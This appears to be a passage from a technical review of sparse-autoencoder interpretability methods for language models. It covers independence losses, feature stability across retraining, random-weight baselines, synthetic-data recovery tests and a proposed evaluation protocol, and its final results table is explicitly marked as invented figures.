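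The networks trained to match a target distribution had lower normalised HSIC than VICReg and a non-negative version of it, which penalise only covariance. This fits the argument that removing correlation leaves other dependence behind. But two contrastive methods also had low HSIC without any term for independence, so matching a distribution isn't the only way to achieve low HSIC. The target distribution would also suit an SAE poorly, because it makes every feature fire equally often.

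HSIC between pairs of features still misses dependence that appears only among three or more, as in the earlier example of three features for language and register, where any two determine the third. Total correlation, the sum of the features' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, would detect this. In the example, it is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. Kuang and colleagues use HSIC because they consider total correlation intractable to estimate in many dimensions.

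Researchers have used HSIC as a loss term in other kinds of model. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) adds a multi-variable version of HSIC to a variational autoencoder's loss to make chosen parts of the code independent. There seems to be no published test of an HSIC or total-correlation loss on a language-model SAE.

The main objection to decorrelation would also apply to HSIC. If two features are only ever on or off, they are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated, and their normalised HSIC with the equal-or-not kernel equals their squared correlation. In the toy model, an HSIC loss would therefore favour absorption just as strongly. HSIC could improve on decorrelation only where activation strength matters or, in its multivariable version, where more than two features are involved.

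## Checking results against retraining, random baselines and known answers

A new loss can seem to help because one training run was lucky, or because random features would pass the same test. Testers can check for luck by retraining the SAE from different starting weights. They can check the test itself by scoring an SAE that had little chance to learn anything. They can also train on artificial data, where they know which features a perfect SAE would find. Retraining comes first because it also shows how much every other score varies by chance.

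### Retraining with a different seed

A random seed sets the SAE's weights before training. If the SAE finds concepts that the language model really uses, a second run with another seed should find them too. The features will be in a different order, so the tester has to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use this procedure:

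1. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder directions.
2. In each case, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

One-to-one pairing prevents duplicate features in one SAE from all matching the same feature in the other. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the first SAE have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature A in the second, and both have a similarity of 0.2 with feature B. Both have A as their nearest neighbour, but only feature 1 can be paired with it, so feature 2 is left without a good match. In practice, the choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours hardly changed the results.

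Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction fell when SAEs had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training.

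A feature can have a clear description and still fail to recur when the SAE is retrained. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its counterpart in the retrained SAE was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

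### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Testers can measure how often a feature reappears by training many SAEs with different random seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a feature whose cosine similarity to it is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

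The unstable features had less effect on the model. Removing them barely changed reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Stability depends on the sparsity rule and the active budget, so we need to compare losses at the same L0.

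| SAE on GPT-2 | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local solutions where training can stop. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several sets of features can be equally good. If some concepts lie in one plane, for example, different pairs of axes can describe that plane, and training may find a different pair with each seed. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, where 20 of those directions lay in a single plane. The features for the other 80 recurred almost every time, but those for the plane only about a quarter of the time.

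The real subspaces are much larger than a plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable features from one seed's decoder directions. It worked almost as well on other seeds, with an F1 of up to about 0.73, whereas labelling every feature unstable would give at most about 0.18. Unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable region, although the experiment doesn't prove that a free choice of axes causes all the instability.

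If a feature fails this check, it may still describe something real, but we shouldn't treat it as a unit that the model uses. A claim about the subspace it belongs to may be safer. Passing doesn't show that a feature is correct, because training can produce the same error with every seed. In the toy model, for example, the L1 penalty favors the absorbing solution whatever the starting weights. Repeating a benchmark doesn't replace this check. Jin and colleagues averaged C²R's scores over five runs, which shows how much the scores vary but not whether the same features return.

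### More data and shared starting weights

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched those of the 500-million-vector SAE rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Even with 5 million vectors, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-vector SAE, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stopped changing with more data.

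To tell how far 29% is from the best achievable figure, we would need to know how well two SAEs trained on 500 million vectors match. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, more training stopped reducing the share of unstable features at 10 billion tokens, when it was near 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SAEs will converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and only one set of features is best. Persistent disagreement suggests that at least one of those conditions fails.

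Matches can also come from shared starting weights. Two of the features in Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values after 10% of training. If two directions each have a similarity of 0.9 with the same starting direction and have otherwise moved independently, their similarity with each other is 0.81, so they would pass the 0.7 threshold even if they didn't represent the same concept.

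### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to make features more stable by linking the encoder to the decoder. For every feature, they require

$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1,$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder vector and $d_i$ the decoder direction. Instead of adding a penalty, they calculate the encoder vector from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

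If $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.4, 0.3)$, the formula gives $e_i = (1, 0.3)$, so the dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$ is 1. Ignoring the offset, an input of $2d_i$ gives the feature an activation of 2, and the feature reconstructs the input exactly. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many features but near zero for others, which Brzozowski and Chung regard as artefacts of training.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, aligned TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features agreed more closely across seeds throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this agreement as the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. That average doesn't measure the share of features that would pass a one-to-one test.

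Aligned training reduced the number of dead features to nearly zero, which may explain part of the gain. Suppose 80% of features are alive and have an average similarity of 0.8, while the dead 20% average 0.1. The overall average is 0.66, and leaving out the dead features would raise it to 0.8 without making any live feature more stable.

The constraint also permits absorption. Both features of the toy model's absorbing solution satisfy it, since $(c_1 - c_2) \cdot c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 \cdot (c_1 + c_2) = 1$. Aligned training could therefore make absorbed features more consistent without correcting them.

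### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues compare trained SAEs with versions that keep some weights at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay fixed. In the frozen-encoder version, training changes nothing in the encoder except its activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, while the encoder trains freely. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features.

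| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | *RAVEL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training found the concepts the model uses.

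However, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, so the abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Its figures for probing and *RAVEL* come from different baselines. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for *RAVEL*. The other comparisons don't show that the methods are equal, because there were only three runs per setting.

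Doing nothing scores 0.5 on *RAVEL*, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is a poor result. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs because those SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53.

Only the soft-frozen SAE kept up with full training on *RAVEL* at layer 12, and its directions are not very random. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, but it can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any concept perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The permitted changes therefore leave room for a good deal of learning, although Korznikov and colleagues call them very small. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to such a concept from 0.6 to 0.31, and the *RAVEL* score fell to 0.681.

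Retraining would show that the soft-frozen SAE's features depend on the random seed. If two runs with different seeds each learned a feature with a similarity of 0.6 to the same concept, the two features would have a similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ to each other, below the 0.7 threshold that about half the features in the GPT-2 SAEs passed in nearly every run.

A different baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights could still have features with plausible descriptions. This may be because a random transformer's activation vectors still depend on its input words, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2. Automated interpretation could still give high scores on the random model,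 but most of the stable features, which reappear when the SAE is retrained, were gone, so retraining detected a failure that the descriptions did not.

When a random baseline matches a trained SAE, the score isn't evidence that training found meaningful features, though the features might still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend judging each score separately. Since these tests can miss large differences in training, matching scores, such as those of OrtSAE and BatchTopK, are weak evidence that two losses produce equally good features.

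### Artificial data with known features

Artificial data lets testers compare an SAE's features with the directions used to generate the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 directions chosen from 3,200 known directions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0, and counted a known direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

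When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 directions, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%.

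The SAEs mainly found the common directions, which helps explain how they reconstructed so much while missing most of the dictionary. With the frequencies used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore described the data better than its recovery rate suggests.

This test may be harder than the real task in one respect, because so many directions share only 100 dimensions. If every direction has strength 1 and the encoder uses the true directions, about 40 absent directions would score higher than a typical present one. With Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, about 74,000 random directions and 160 active features, about six would. TopK's success shows that the artificial task is solvable, but the other designs' failure on it may not carry over to real models. TopK's large advantage did not carry over to GPT-2,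 where TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical reconstruction and stability.

SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with more structured correlations between features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four designs on it with 20 and 100 active features. Recovery is the average similarity between each true feature and the closest learned one.

| Design | Variance explained, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
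|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK with 20 active features and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same variance, but TopK recovered the true features much better. Matryoshka had the lowest recovery despite the lowest absorption in several tests on real models, so reducing absorption is evidently not enough to recover a whole dictionary.

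If a method fails on artificial data, it can miss the true features even when they exist in the form it assumes. Passing is useful evidence only if the artificial data resemble the model's activation vectors. The same limit applies to mathematical guarantees. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training algorithm recovers every true feature under certain conditions. The algorithm adjusts each feature's offset during training to control how often the feature fires. The proof assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions, none with a negative strength. It doesn't establish whether a language model's activation vectors meet its conditions.

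None of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data uses an invariance or orthogonality loss. Erdogan and Lucic came close to checking an invariance loss against known answers in their rotation experiment, where they knew the contents of every image but not the true feature directions inside the network. A direct test could use generated pairs of vectors that share some known features and differ in others. A good invariance loss should keep the shared features active and let the rest change.

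The 3,200 random directions already provide a demanding test of orthogonality. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, so a dictionary that scored 0.1 on this measure could not be correct. A loss that separates directions would have to reduce false overlap without removing this real overlap.

### A test protocol

Suppose we want to know whether an orthogonality penalty gives cleaner control over concepts in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

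1. Choose one dictionary size, one amount of training data and one L0, such as 60. Check the L0 on new text, because an SAE can miss its target.
2. Tune the penalty on validation data, then keep it fixed. Tune the ordinary SAE with equal care.
3. Train five SAEs with the penalty and five without it, using different starting weights for each.
4. Train a frozen-decoder SAE and a soft-frozen SAE, with at least three seeds each and the same L0.
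5. Within each group, measure how many live features recur under one-to-one matching.
6. Compare the groups on at least one score that the penalty does not optimise. *RAVEL* suits this claim because it measures control. For a loss that trains on MonoScore, MonoScore would not qualify.

The results might look like these invented figures:

| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | *RAVEL* | Features that recur |
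|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.70 | 45% |
| With penalty | 0.11 | 0.74 | 46% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Frozen decoder | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0% |

The lower cosine is not evidence of better features, since the frozen decoder's random directions have an even lower one. The gain of 0.04 on *RAVEL* is also too small to distinguish from chance. The standard deviation across Korznikov and colleagues' three fully trained BatchTopK runs at this layer was 0.049. With that much variation and five SAEs in each group, the difference would need to be about 0.07. A rise to 0.80 would support the claim of cleaner control if neither the cause score nor the isolation score fell.
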